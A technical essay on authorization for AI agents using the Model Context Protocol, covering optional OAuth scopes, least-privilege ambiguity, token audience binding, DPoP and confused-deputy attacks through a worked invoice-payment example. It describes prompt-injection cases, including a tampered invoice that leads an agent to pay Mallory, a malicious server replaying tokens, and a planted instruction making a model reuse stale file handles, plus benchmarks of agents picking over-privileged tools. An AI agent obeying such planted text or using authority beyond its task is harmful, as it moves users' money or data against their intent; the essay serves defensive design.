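Cloudflare responded to broad requests by letting developers mark some of their application's scopes as optional, so that users can deselect them on the consent page. In *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez give the example of an MCP server that might request many permissions because an agent could in theory use them all, even though most users wouldn't want an agent to have them. The article also describes an application that requests four scopes. The user can decline `workers-kv-storage.write` and `zone.read`, but must accept the other two or refuse the whole request. The token contains only the scopes the user approved, so the application has to check which ones it received.

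Partial consent predates Cloudflare's optional scopes. OAuth has always allowed an authorization server to grant less than a client requests. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* notes that GitHub lets users edit an application's scopes and that Google shows separate checkboxes for many of them. Cloudflare's addition lets developers decide which scopes users may decline. This keeps a user from breaking an application by accident, but a developer can also mark every scope as required. Even when scopes are optional, the page grants the full set by default, so the benefit depends on users unticking boxes. Each box also covers a whole kind of action, so in the invoice task a user could decline `files:write` but could not exclude the 1,999 irrelevant files under `files:read`.

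MCP's step-up procedure combines the new scopes with those the client previously *requested*, so a client that follows this union rule literally will ask again for a scope the user has declined, which could undo the refusal. Elsewhere the specification refers to scopes previously *granted*, and a client that used those instead would avoid the problem.

Jia and Peng, who work at Huawei, instead aim to ask the user for approval only once. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft of August 2026, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that maintains OAuth. It adds a field to each tool's description that lists the scopes the tool requires. The agent plans its workflow, looks up the scopes for every step, and groups them by authorization server. It then removes duplicates and any scope that a broader one in the list already includes. In their example, an agent that reads a document, updates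 it and creates a calendar event requests `drive.write` and `calendar.write`, because `drive.write` includes reading. The user approves one list for each authorization server, and the agent then runs the whole workflow.

If the file server and the payment server shared an authorization server, the user in the invoice task would approve `files:read` and `payments:send` together, before anyone had opened the invoice. The draft says its approach preserves least privilege, but this is true only of the workflow as a whole, if at all. In the example with four operations, the user would see one consent page instead of four, but the token would have all four scopes from the start. Adding up the scopes the agent holds during each operation gives 16, compared with 10 under step-up authorization and 4 if each operation had only the scope it needed.

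Jia and Peng acknowledge this drawback, which they call residual privilege. They recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke the last token when the workflow ends. In the example, this would cut the total from 16 to 10, the same as step-up authorization but with three fewer consent pages. They also warn of "blind signing", in which a user approves a long list of scopes without understanding it, and suggest that consent pages group scopes by step.

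The saving depends on the agent planning its steps correctly in advance. An agent that can't predict its third step until it sees the result of the second will still need step-up authorization, which the draft requires every agent to support. The union rule would then apply again to an MCP client, because the scopes it had dropped still count as previously requested.

### Permission that outlasts its purpose

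*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines how much it matters if a coding agent keeps a permission after the step that needed it. The study uses PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools. In one task, an agent adding a timeout option to one source file finds that it must also change a second, `src/serialization.py`, and asks PORTICO for access. PORTICO checks the request against a contract that someone wrote for the task and issues a handle, a reference that works only for the files and actions in that grant. When the relevant tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The model can't extend or end the grant by announcing that the work is finished, because PORTICO makes those changes only in response to events from trusted software or people.

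The comparison system issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. In that respect it resembles an MCP client under the union rule, although its grants cover particular files, whereas a scope covers every file. In ten runs each, both systems completed the task and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its reason for access had ended, the comparison system allowed it in all ten runs and PORTICO in none. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, the comparison system carried out all six forbidden writes and PORTICO carried out none. In six further cases, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was given a planted instruction to reuse its old handle. The result was the same for file changes, changes to version-control data and network requests.

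These scores follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never cancels a permission will honour it later. Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted writes a conformance check and says the live cases don't estimate how often attacks succeed. The experiments do show that a model will follow a planted instruction to use leftover authority, and that cancelling the authority can stop the misuse without disrupting the task.

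Cancelling access can leave tasks unfinished, though. Across 42 combinations of coding task and model, the system that kept every grant finished all 42 and PORTICO finished 31. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended access too early or left no way to renew it, and to models that didn't request a new grant. The union rule avoids these failures because it never removes access.

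PORTICO's contracts also state which event ends each grant, information that an MCP authorization server lacks. In the invoice task, the natural time to cancel `payments:send` is when Bob's $100 payment goes through. Step-up authorization has no matching step for giving a scope back, so unless the client revokes the token, the agent can keep sending money until the token expires.

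## Whether a task has a smallest sufficient set of scopes

Cancelling a scope once it is no longer needed limits how long an agent holds it, but someone still has to decide which scopes to grant. The usual rule is least privilege, which means granting only what the task requires. Microsoft tells developers to grant the permissions "with the least-permissive access required" for the task. This rule depends on the assumption that, of two sets of scopes that are each sufficient for the task, one is smaller.

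In the invoice task, `files:read` is the smallest sufficient set of scopes on the file server, because it is enough for the task and adding `files:write` only permits more. But suppose the server also had an `invoices:manage` scope, which lets its holder read, edit and delete invoices but gives no access to other files. An agent could then read invoice 118 with either scope. `files:read` would also let it read the user's contracts, while `invoices:manage` would also let it delete invoices. Since each scope permits something the other doesn't, the task would no longer have a single smallest sufficient set.

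Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's table gives the scopes that permit each of 23,852 methods, which are single operations such as listing calendar events. A program needs only one of a method's scopes to call it, and 46% of the methods that have any scope have more than one. Microsoft's table is for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 mail, files and user accounts. It has 919 permissions and 22,305 endpoint bindings, which are entries that connect permissions to endpoints, Graph's equivalent of methods.

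### Comparing two grants

Xu's comparison does not require judging how dangerous a scope is. Here, a grant is a set of scopes, and a task *T* is a set of operations.

1. For each scope *s*, *M(s)* is the set of operations that *s* permits, according to the vendor's table.
2. For a grant *F*, *A(F)* is the union of *M(s)* over all the scopes in *F*, or everything the holder can do.
3. *F* is sufficient for *T* if *T* ⊆ *A(F)*.
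4. *F* is smaller than *G* if *A(G)* contains everything in *A(F)* and something more. If each permits something the other doesn't, the two are incomparable.
5. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller.

If grants that permit the same operations count as one, a task's minimal grants always form an antichain, meaning none contains another. The task has a smallest grant if the antichain has exactly one member, but not if it has two or more. In the invented example, `files:read` and `invoices:manage` form an antichain for the task of reading an invoice.

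Xu found a real case in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and querying large datasets. Two scopes are minimal for reading information about a BigQuery project:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

Xu classifies a method as changing something mainly by the type of web request it uses, which is probably why a read-only scope has any such methods. Under least privilege, a company most worried about leaks would choose `bigquery`, because it exposes fewer services, while one most worried about damage would choose the read-only scope.

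Counting doesn't settle which of two incomparable grants is smaller, because the answer depends on what one counts. Xu scored such grants by how many operations they permit, how many of those operations change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the incomparable pairs on Google, and for 15.7% to 23.4% in Graph's two main authorization modes.

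### How often there is no smallest grant

On Graph, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique minimum, depending on whether an application acted for a work user, for a personal user or on its own. On Google the figure was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes the gap to Google's finer scopes within each service.

Xu generated these tasks from the tables rather than observing them in agents' work. A Google task consists of every method for one type of resource, such as everything a program can do to calendar events. A Graph task is a group of endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. Real requests often need only one or two of these operations, so the rates don't measure how often a working agent meets the problem. The Google figure doesn't depend much on the grouping, since random sets of two, three or five methods gave rates of 3.4% to 4.0%. Xu did not run this check on Graph. Many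 of the Graph cases also come from the same few sets of permissions. In the largest mode, 147 tasks without a smallest grant share 51 antichains.

When a task has more than one minimal grant, the grants can differ greatly in how many operations they permit. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one permits 6 and another permits 265.

Whether a task has a smallest sufficient set of scopes is a separate problem from the growth of an agent's scopes during a session. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows, each within one Google API, in which a program took the narrowest available grant at every step. The program ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Choosing the grant at a single step is difficult when "narrowest" has more than one meaning.

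### Benchmarks and privilege scales

To test whether agents take too much privilege, researchers need a right answer to score against, and most get one by ranking permissions on a scale. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose among skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task that also state which actions the agent may take. They ranked the skills on five levels, from observing to bulk administration, and counted the lowest-level skill that could handle the request as the right answer. They built the skill library so that only one skill would qualify. Ten models that were not told to prefer low privilege failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests, mostly by choosing a skill that was too powerful.

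Even in a library built this way, the order wasn't always clear. Two of the researchers independently checked 200 answers and disagreed on seven, mainly over whether the minimum was one broad tool or several narrow ones.

Yang, Bu and colleagues took a similar approach with ToolPrivBench in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each of its 544 scenarios offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which can complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes return temporary errors. Reviewers discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios.

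In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran those scenarios with a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 in each tool's description. This cut premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. However, an independent rater agreed with the researchers' classes for only 82% of a sample of 150 tools. Most disagreements were about whether a tool counted as "write" or "administer".

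These experiments are good evidence that models often pick a broad tool when a plainly narrower one would do. They can't show what a model should do in the BigQuery case, because they exclude such cases by design.

Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4, and Xu found that in the two main modes this rating puts 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs on the same level. For example, an application can list and create one kind of permission record with either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11, and both are level 4. But the rating also ties about 61% of pairs in which one grant contains the other, so most of the ties probably occur because the scale has only four levels, not because the grants are incomparable.

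### How MiniScope chooses

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes a minimal set of scopes for an agent's plan. The program sits between the agent and the user's services and holds the user's real credentials without sharing them with the agent. It uses each service's documentation, which shows the scopes that permit each method, to arrange the scopes in a hierarchy. One scope is below another if the higher scope permits all the lower scope's methods and at least one more.

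The hierarchy alone often doesn't settle which scope to request. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimization problem. For each scope *s*, *x(s)* is 1 if MiniScope requests the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

```
minimize     the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes s
such that    every call in the plan has at least one scope s
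             that permits it and has x(s) = 1
```

Scopes the user has already granted stay at 1. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scopes and blocks calls outside the approved set.

MiniScope depends on an assumption about the cost of each scope, which Zhu and colleagues set to the number of methods the scope permits. For BigQuery, MiniScope would pick `bigquery`, which permits 286 methods, over the read-only scope, which permits 565. If the cost were the number of methods that change something, it would pick the read-only scope. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost, and they leave the question of which is best to other work. But they also use the cost to grade language models that choose scopes, and count a sufficient answer as overprivileged if it has a higher cost than MiniScope's. If a model chose the read-only scope for BigQuery, its answer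 would count as overprivileged even though the choice is defensible.

Adding up the number of methods in each scope can also give the wrong answer when a smallest grant exists. In our own example, a plan has two calls, and one broad scope permits both, along with eight other methods. Two narrower scopes each permit seven methods, including a different one of the two calls. They share five methods, so together they permit nine, all of them among the broad scope's ten. The narrower pair is the smaller grant by Xu's definition. MiniScope counts the shared methods twice, gets a total of 14 for the pair and 10 for the broad scope, and requests the broad scope.

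Computing a smallest sufficient set is still useful, because many real grants are too large by any measure. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested scopes for 12 methods when 5 would have covered the tools it offered. The connector advertised only reading, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete events. For the harder cases, Xu recommends that a system like MiniScope show the user the competing minimal grants instead of choosing silently. The person who bears the risk then makes the decision, but also has more to read.

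### What models choose

Xu also gave the choice to six frontier models from different vendors. In 1,708 decisions on Graph tasks, each model saw a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some strictly larger, and had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but chose the one with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time.

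Some of that gap could reflect reasonable preferences, such as accepting more operations overall so that fewer of them can change anything. But in 22.1% of decisions, the model chose a grant that another option on the list matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures. No weighting of those measures would favor such a choice. Nearly all of these grants were minimal, so a benchmark that checks only for minimality would give them full marks.

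The 99.0% figure is consistent with the high failure rates in the other benchmarks because Xu's models chose from a complete list and were explicitly told to minimize authority. A deployed agent has to compose its own request, often without such an instruction.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Xu observes that a vendor could remove any antichain by adding a permission that covers only what the competing grants have in common. In the invented example, that permission would be `invoices:read`. The argument that follows extends this idea and is ours, not Xu's.

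Suppose each operation had its own permission, which allowed only that operation. For a task *T*, let *F* be the set of permissions for the operations in *T*. Then *A(F)* = *T*. Any other sufficient grant *G* must satisfy *T* ⊆ *A(G)*, so *A(F)* ⊆ *A(G)*. *F* is therefore the smallest sufficient grant, even if the vendor keeps its broad scopes. The choice between `files:read` and `invoices:manage` is ambiguous only because each bundles the operation the agent needs with others it doesn't.

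The argument holds for a fixed set of operations, but an agent may have several ways to do a job. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that alternative plans may need resources that can't be ranked against each other. If Bob had also emailed the invoice, the agent could read it from the file server or from the user's mail. Each plan would have its own smallest grant, and nobody could tell from a catalogue of permissions which plan was better.

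The result also depends on what counts as an operation. With one permission per method, a grant for `read_file` would be the unique minimum but would still cover all 2,000 files. To match the task, the operation has to specify the file, as in "read invoice 118". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of scopes.

Unbundling requires vendors to issue and describe many more permissions. The ten applications that Zhu and colleagues studied, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, have 208 scopes between them. One permission per method would require 933. Separate read and write permissions for each file would replace our file server's two scopes with 4,000 permissions.

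People have to find and understand narrower scopes before they can use them. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), Microsoft keeps adding narrower permissions to Graph, but these are no use to administrators who don't know about them. Narrower scopes also mean more prompts for users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, with a language model standing in for a security-conscious user. Approving each method separately took about four times as many confirmations as approving MiniScope's groups. They kept MiniScope fairly coarse because people who see too many prompts may start to approve everything unread. A server could avoid a huge catalogue of scopes by creating a grant for one action only when an agent needs it, but someone would still have to decide whether to approve each grant.

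## Tying a token to one server

A scope describes what a token permits, but not which servers should accept it. Many file services could use the scope `files:read`, and if they all trusted the same authorization server, a token meant for one might work at the others. OAuth addresses this with the token's audience, which identifies the server or servers the token is meant for.

A client asks for a particular audience with the `resource` parameter, which Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig define in *RFC 8707*. Its value is normally a web address. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to send it twice, when they open the consent page and when they exchange the authorization code for a token. In the invoice task, both requests to the authorization server include this line:

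```
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Ffiles.example.com%2Fmcp
```

This is the file server's address, `https://files.example.com/mcp`, encoded for use in a web request. The authorization server writes it into the token, which decodes to something like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub":   "user-4821",
  "exp":   1796472000,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "aud":   "https://files.example.com/mcp"
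}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the expiry time in seconds since 1970, the scope and the audience. The authorization server signs them together, so nobody can change the audience without invalidating the token. Other tokens are random strings, so a server that receives one queries the authorization server about it, and the reply can include the same `aud` field.

If someone sends this token to the payment server at `https://pay.example.com/mcp`, the server must refuse the request with a 401 because the token's audience is a different server. It must do so even though the signature is genuine, the token hasn't expired, and the payment server may well trust the issuer. Microsoft's *MCP07* gives a similar example, in which a finance server rejects tokens issued for a human resources server. It recommends checking the audience at the company's gateway and again in each server, in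 case someone misconfigures or bypasses the gateway.

### How a malicious server could reuse a token

In that example, the scope would have prevented a payment anyway. The audience matters more when a malicious server can obtain a token with a scope that is useful elsewhere. Jones, Hunt and Parecki describe such an attack in *RFC 9728*, the standard for the descriptions that MCP servers publish about themselves. In the invoice task, it would work as follows if the file server were malicious and shared an authorization server with the payment server:

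1. The client sends the file server a request without a token. The file server refuses and lists `payments:send` as the required scope.
2. The client requests that scope from the authorization server, because MCP tells clients to treat the list as authoritative.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a token with no audience.
4. The client sends the token to the file server, which uses it at the payment server to pay itself.

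Audience binding stops the last step. The token would still have the scope `payments:send`, but its audience would be the file server, so the payment server would reject it. The same check limits the damage if someone breaks into an honest file server and copies the tokens it has received, because other servers would reject them.

A careful user might also wonder at step 3 why a file server needs permission to send payments. McGuinness and Hanson (2026) warn in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* against relying on users to notice such a mismatch, particularly where the consent page doesn't prominently show which server the token is for. If the attacker's target were another file server, the user would see an ordinary request for `files:read`.

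The malicious server could instead publish a description that gives the payment server's address as its own, so that the client copies that address into the `resource` parameter. Jones and colleagues therefore require the client to compare the address in the description with the one it used to reach the server, and to discard the description unless the two match exactly.

A client can also list several servers in one request. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to list only one, because any server that receives a token with several audiences can use that token at the others.

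### When the authorization server ignores the request

Clients must send the `resource` parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that binding a token to one server works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". RFC 8707 recommends but does not require that an authorization server restrict a token's audience as requested, and allows it to substitute a more general address.

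According to McGuinness and Hanson, an authorization server may also respond with a token that has no restriction, one that works at a default set of servers, or one that covers only some of the servers requested. The client can't reliably tell which kind it received, because OAuth doesn't expect clients to read access tokens, and the response that delivers the token has no field for the server where it is valid. McGuinness and Hanson propose adding one, so that a client could discard a wrongly issued token before sending it.

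If the token has no audience, a payment server that follows MCP's rules will reject it, and the attack fails. But the server will also reject legitimate clients whose tokens come from the same authorization server. Zuplo, which sells software for managing web APIs, similarly warns that a server that checks the audience will refuse every call from clients that never send `resource`. A developer facing these rejections may be tempted to turn the check off. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* documents a setting that does this, which is off by default.

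A default audience that covers every server is more dangerous, because the payment server would accept the stolen token while following the rules. Loose matching can have a similar effect. According to Zuplo, some servers accept an audience that is only the beginning of their own address, and the example code in MCP's Python kit does this. A token for `https://example.com` could then work at both `https://example.com/files` and `https://example.com/pay`.

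### Whether an audience designates a resource

In MCP, the parameter that OAuth calls a "resource indicator" must identify the MCP server, although the name suggests it might identify the particular thing to be acted on. The token in the invoice task is therefore no more specific about invoice 118 than it was with a scope alone.

Campbell and colleagues describe the rights a client requests as the Cartesian product *S* × *R*, which contains every pairing of a scope in *S* with a server in *R*. For the file server, *S* contains only `files:read` and *R* contains only `https://files.example.com/mcp`, so the product has one pair, which covers all 2,000 files.

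For the server as a whole, the token resembles a key in Miller and colleagues' four models, except that it names the server it is for. The holder still chooses separately which server to send it to, but only the named server will accept it.

Tying a token to one server removes some ambient authority, because no single token works everywhere and the client has to send the right one to each server. But the client automatically looks up the token for whichever server the model calls, so if a planted instruction redirects a payment to a stranger, the request still carries a token with the correct audience.

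### An address for every invoice

A token's audience could be narrower than a whole server. The file server could give each of its 2,000 files its own address, such as `https://files.example.com/invoices/118` for invoice 118. A token with that address as its audience and the scope `files:read` would let its holder read only that invoice.

RFC 8707 would allow a client to request a token for the address of a single invoice. Clients should normally use the base address of a whole service, so that one token works throughout it, but the RFC allows an exception when a client has specific knowledge that calls for a different address. It also recommends longer addresses where several customers share a server, so that one customer can't use a token to reach another's data. Addresses for individual invoices would extend the same idea.

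MCP makes it harder to limit a token to one invoice because every call to the file server goes to the same address, `/mcp`, with the invoice's path inside the message. Since the `resource` parameter must identify an MCP server, each invoice would have to become its own MCP server, perhaps at `https://files.example.com/invoices/118/mcp`. One program could serve all 2,000 addresses, but under RFC 9728 it would have to publish a separate description for each. The host would also need a separate MCP client for every invoice the agent opened, and the authorization server would have to recognize all the addresses.

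This adds no token requests or consent pages for an agent that reads only invoice 118. An agent that reads every file would need 2,000 tokens instead of one, and the user might face 2,000 consent pages. RFC 8707 offers a way to reduce the number of pages. In one of its examples, a user approves access to a calendar server and a contacts server together. The client gets a token for the calendar server, then uses its refresh token to get another for the contacts server without asking the user again.

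That method suits a handful of invoices better than 2,000. We estimate that a request listing every address would exceed 100,000 characters, which is longer than most web servers accept and far more than anyone would read. The refresh token also keeps the full original grant, so if the client used it to fetch a token for whichever invoice the model specified, a planted instruction could still lead the agent to any invoice on the approved list.

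If the user approves only invoice 118, the resulting token comes close to a capability. It identifies that invoice and permits reading only that invoice, and nobody can forge it. But the address and the token are still separate strings, whereas a secret link combines them. The holder can't make a narrower token without going back to the authorization server, and can share access only by handing over the same token. Each request can also carry only one access token, so an agent couldn't combine a grant to read one file with a grant to write another in one request.

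Payments fit this scheme less well, because the payment to Bob doesn't exist until the agent makes it. The payment server could define an address such as `https://pay.example.com/bob/100`, but a token for that address would permit any number of $100 payments to Bob until the token expired.

### Tying a token to its holder

The audience restricts where a token works but not who can use it, so a thief who copies the agent's token from a log can use it at the file server until it expires. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens for this reason.

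Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449*, makes a stolen token useless on its own. It works as follows:

1. The client generates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and can show anyone the public key, which checks them.
2. When the client requests a token, it attaches a proof, a short statement signed with the private key that also contains the public key.
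3. The authorization server checks the signature and writes a hash of the public key into the access token.
4. For every request to the file server, the client signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The file server checks the signature, and checks that the public key in the proof matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and was made for this token and this request.

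The signed statement for the call that reads invoice 118 would look like this, with the hash shortened:

```
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1796468460,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2..."
}
```

The signed statement contains a unique identifier, the type of web request, the address, the time, and a hash of the access token. A thief who has only the token can't sign such a statement. A thief who also copies an old statement can reuse it only at the same address and for a short time, and not at all if the file server rejects identifiers it has already seen.

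DPoP is weaker against a holder who wants to share access. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. Even then, the employee could stay at the bank's computer and send requests on someone else's behalf, as Alice could with the password file in Miller's account of authority.

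The proof also doesn't limit what the token's rightful holder may do. It doesn't include `read_file` or `invoices/118.pdf`, because MCP puts both in the message body and DPoP covers only the request type and address. The client would sign the same kind of proof to read one of the user's contracts. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple, and note that developers can add more fields. Adding a hash of the tool's name and arguments would show that the client had sent that exact call, but not that the user wanted it.

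Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the client can make it sign proofs for any request. An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to run code there. A sentence planted in the model's input changes its choice of tool or arguments, and the client signs a valid proof for the resulting call.

The table shows how a receiving server would respond to three kinds of misuse if it enforced only audience binding or only DPoP.

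| Misuse | Audience binding | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious file server sends the agent's token to the payment server | Refuses | Refuses |
| A thief copies the token from a log and uses it at the file server | Accepts | Refuses |
| A planted instruction makes the agent read a different file | Accepts | Accepts |

Fett and colleagues consider DPoP a more robust defence against replay at another server than audience restriction, which they write has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". But DPoP works only if the receiving server checks for it. A payment server that supported only bearer tokens would probably accept a DPoP token without any proof, and only audience restriction would then prevent the replay.

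MCP requires audience binding but has not yet finalized DPoP. An earlier 2026 MCP roadmap listed a DPoP proposal as under review. The August roadmap still includes finalizing DPoP and driving its adoption, and assigns the work to an agent identity working group that was still forming. A server can already announce that it accepts only DPoP tokens by using a metadata field defined in RFC 9728.

Other proposals would also tie tokens to a client's key. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing method for signing web messages. *EPOP* (2026) extends the idea to connections that don't use web requests, and lists MCP among its uses.

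### What public servers do

The research lab letsauth publishes a table of 39 public MCP servers and 23 requirements of the July 2026 revision. Brennenstuhl, who runs the lab, describes the table in *Agent authorization, on the record*. By 3 November 2026, the lab had observations for 611 of the 897 combinations of server and requirement. It marks the other 286 (32%) as unknown rather than as failures.

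The lab's scanner reads public metadata, so it can check whether a server meets the requirements to publish its description, give the description's location in its 401 refusal, and list scopes in the description. It has scanned 36 of the 39 servers. It can't check whether a server rejects tokens issued for somewhere else, because that would mean sending the server such a token. Evidence on audience validation has to come from other sources, such as a server's documentation or code.

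WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, wrote in September that developers still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and the server's audience check. Both had been required since June 2025. WorkOS benefits commercially when developers find authorization difficult, but its claim about the parameter is consistent with Zuplo's warning that some clients never send it.

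## One token for many tools, and the confused deputy

Even when every server checks the audience of its tokens, an agent's authority can spread in three ways. One token usually works for every tool on its server. A server may forward its token to another service, which MCP calls token passthrough. One agent may also hold tokens for several servers, so text from one server can influence what the agent does on another. MCP forbids only token passthrough. The invoice task is exposed to the third problem because it needs an agent that holds two tokens.

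### The header and the arguments

Suppose someone has tampered with invoice 118 and added a line saying that Bob's invoices are now payable to Mallory. The agent reads the file, and the model acts on the line. The client then sends the payment server this request, again trimmed to its essentials:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJraWQi...
Mcp-Name: send_payment

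{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_payment",
            "arguments": {"payee": "Mallory", "amount": 100}}}
```

The client supplied the token, as the Model Context Protocol requires for every request, while the model supplied the tool, the payee and the amount after reading a document that a stranger had altered. The permission and the target come from different sources, and the client combines them only when it builds the request. If payments used capabilities, nobody could name Mallory as the payee without also supplying a permission to pay Mallory, which the user never gave the agent.

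The payment server can follow every rule and still send the money, because the token is valid. The server doesn't receive the conversation in which the user asked the agent to pay Bob.

The `Mcp-Name` line is new in the July 2026 revision. Clients copy the tool's name into it so that gateways can route a request without reading the body. A server's developers can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers, such as the payee into `Mcp-Param-Payee`. The payee would then appear right below the token, but only as a copy of what the model wrote. The server must reject a request whose headers and body disagree, but a match doesn't show that the user chose the payee. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers warns that the values "may be influenced by an LLM", and requires servers to check any value that implies access to a resource against the user's permissions. A payment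 to Mallory would pass that check, because the user is allowed to pay anyone.

MCP deliberately separates names from permissions. For example, a server may use a handle, such as a shopping basket number, to keep state between calls. For servers that use authorization, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization for it on every call. This is sensible because the handle is in the model's context, and a planted instruction could get the model to reveal it. A thief who learned the handle would still need the user's token. But the check doesn't help if the instruction makes the model use a different handle that belongs to the same user.

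A server may hide tools that the caller's scopes don't cover, but MCP doesn't require this. It also doesn't require a separate permission for each tool, as tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, points out. According to the blog, nearly every deployed server treats a connected agent as authorized for everything the server offers. That would be consistent with the broad scopes in published examples, such as Cloudflare's `mcp:write`. If the payment server also had a tool that raised the account's payment limit, and its developers put that tool under `payments:send`, the agent could use the same token to raise the limit.

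A person could still catch the switch to Mallory. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show the user a tool's arguments before sending them, and let the user refuse the call. This is the only point where someone who knows about Bob might see the payee before the money moves. But clients don't have to follow the recommendation, and it depends on the user reading the prompt.

### Whose authority the agent misuses

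By Hardy's account, the agent is a confused deputy. It uses the user's authority on a target chosen by whoever altered the invoice, and that person has no authority over the user's money. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term in the same sense: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack more narrowly, as one in which the user lacks a permission that the agent has. In its example, an employee asks to see everyone's salaries, and an agent with administrative access to the personnel database fetches them. By this definition, the payment to Mallory isn't a confused-deputy attack, because the user is entitled to make it.

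The choice of definition affects which remedy looks sufficient. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions would stop it from fetching the salaries, but the agent in the invoice task already works within those permissions and still pays Mallory.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies several differences between agents and the operating-system programs that Hardy's term first described. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and its authority comes through a chain of people, programs and services. The attacker's request also arrives inside a document or a tool's output rather than as an explicit command. Tymshare's customer had to run the compiler and type the name of the billing file, while Mallory only has to alter an invoice and wait for somebody's agent to read it.

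### The confused deputy in MCP's guidance

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term for an attack on MCP servers that act as proxies. A proxy offers tools to MCP clients and carries out their requests through another company's service. Suppose a proxy does this for an accounting service. The accounting service's authorization server knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever MCP client is behind the request, and it uses a browser cookie to remember that the user has approved that ID. The proxy also lets new MCP clients register themselves. The attack then works as follows:

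1. The user connects an honest client through the proxy and approves access on the accounting service's consent page. The cookie records the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, and gives an address the attacker controls as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The accounting service's authorization server recognizes the proxy's ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
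5. The proxy issues an authorization code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token at the proxy, and can now use the accounting service as the user.

The hashed secret that normally protects authorization codes doesn't help, because the attacker started the request and knows the secret. The proxy is the confused deputy because it uses one client's approval to benefit another client. The accounting service can't tell the clients apart because requests from both carry the proxy's ID, much as Tymshare's operating system identified only the compiler.

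MCP requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each self-registered client before forwarding the user to the accounting service. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes it requests at the accounting service, and the address that will receive the result. If the proxy uses a cookie to record consent, the cookie must apply to only one client. With these protections, a user who clicked the attacker's link would see a page naming an unfamiliar client and could refuse. The attack still works on proxies that allow the now-deprecated self-registration and lack these protections.

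MCP's other remedy is to ban token passthrough. Suppose the file server keeps its files with a storage company and forwards the agent's token to that company. Either the storage company must accept a token meant for the file server, or the file server must accept one meant for the storage company, so at least one of them is not checking the token's audience. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes other risks. Clients could take the same token straight to the storage company and bypass the file server's rate limits. The storage company's logs could attribute requests to the wrong party, and a thief with a stolen token could use the file server as a relay. An MCP server that calls another service must therefore use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

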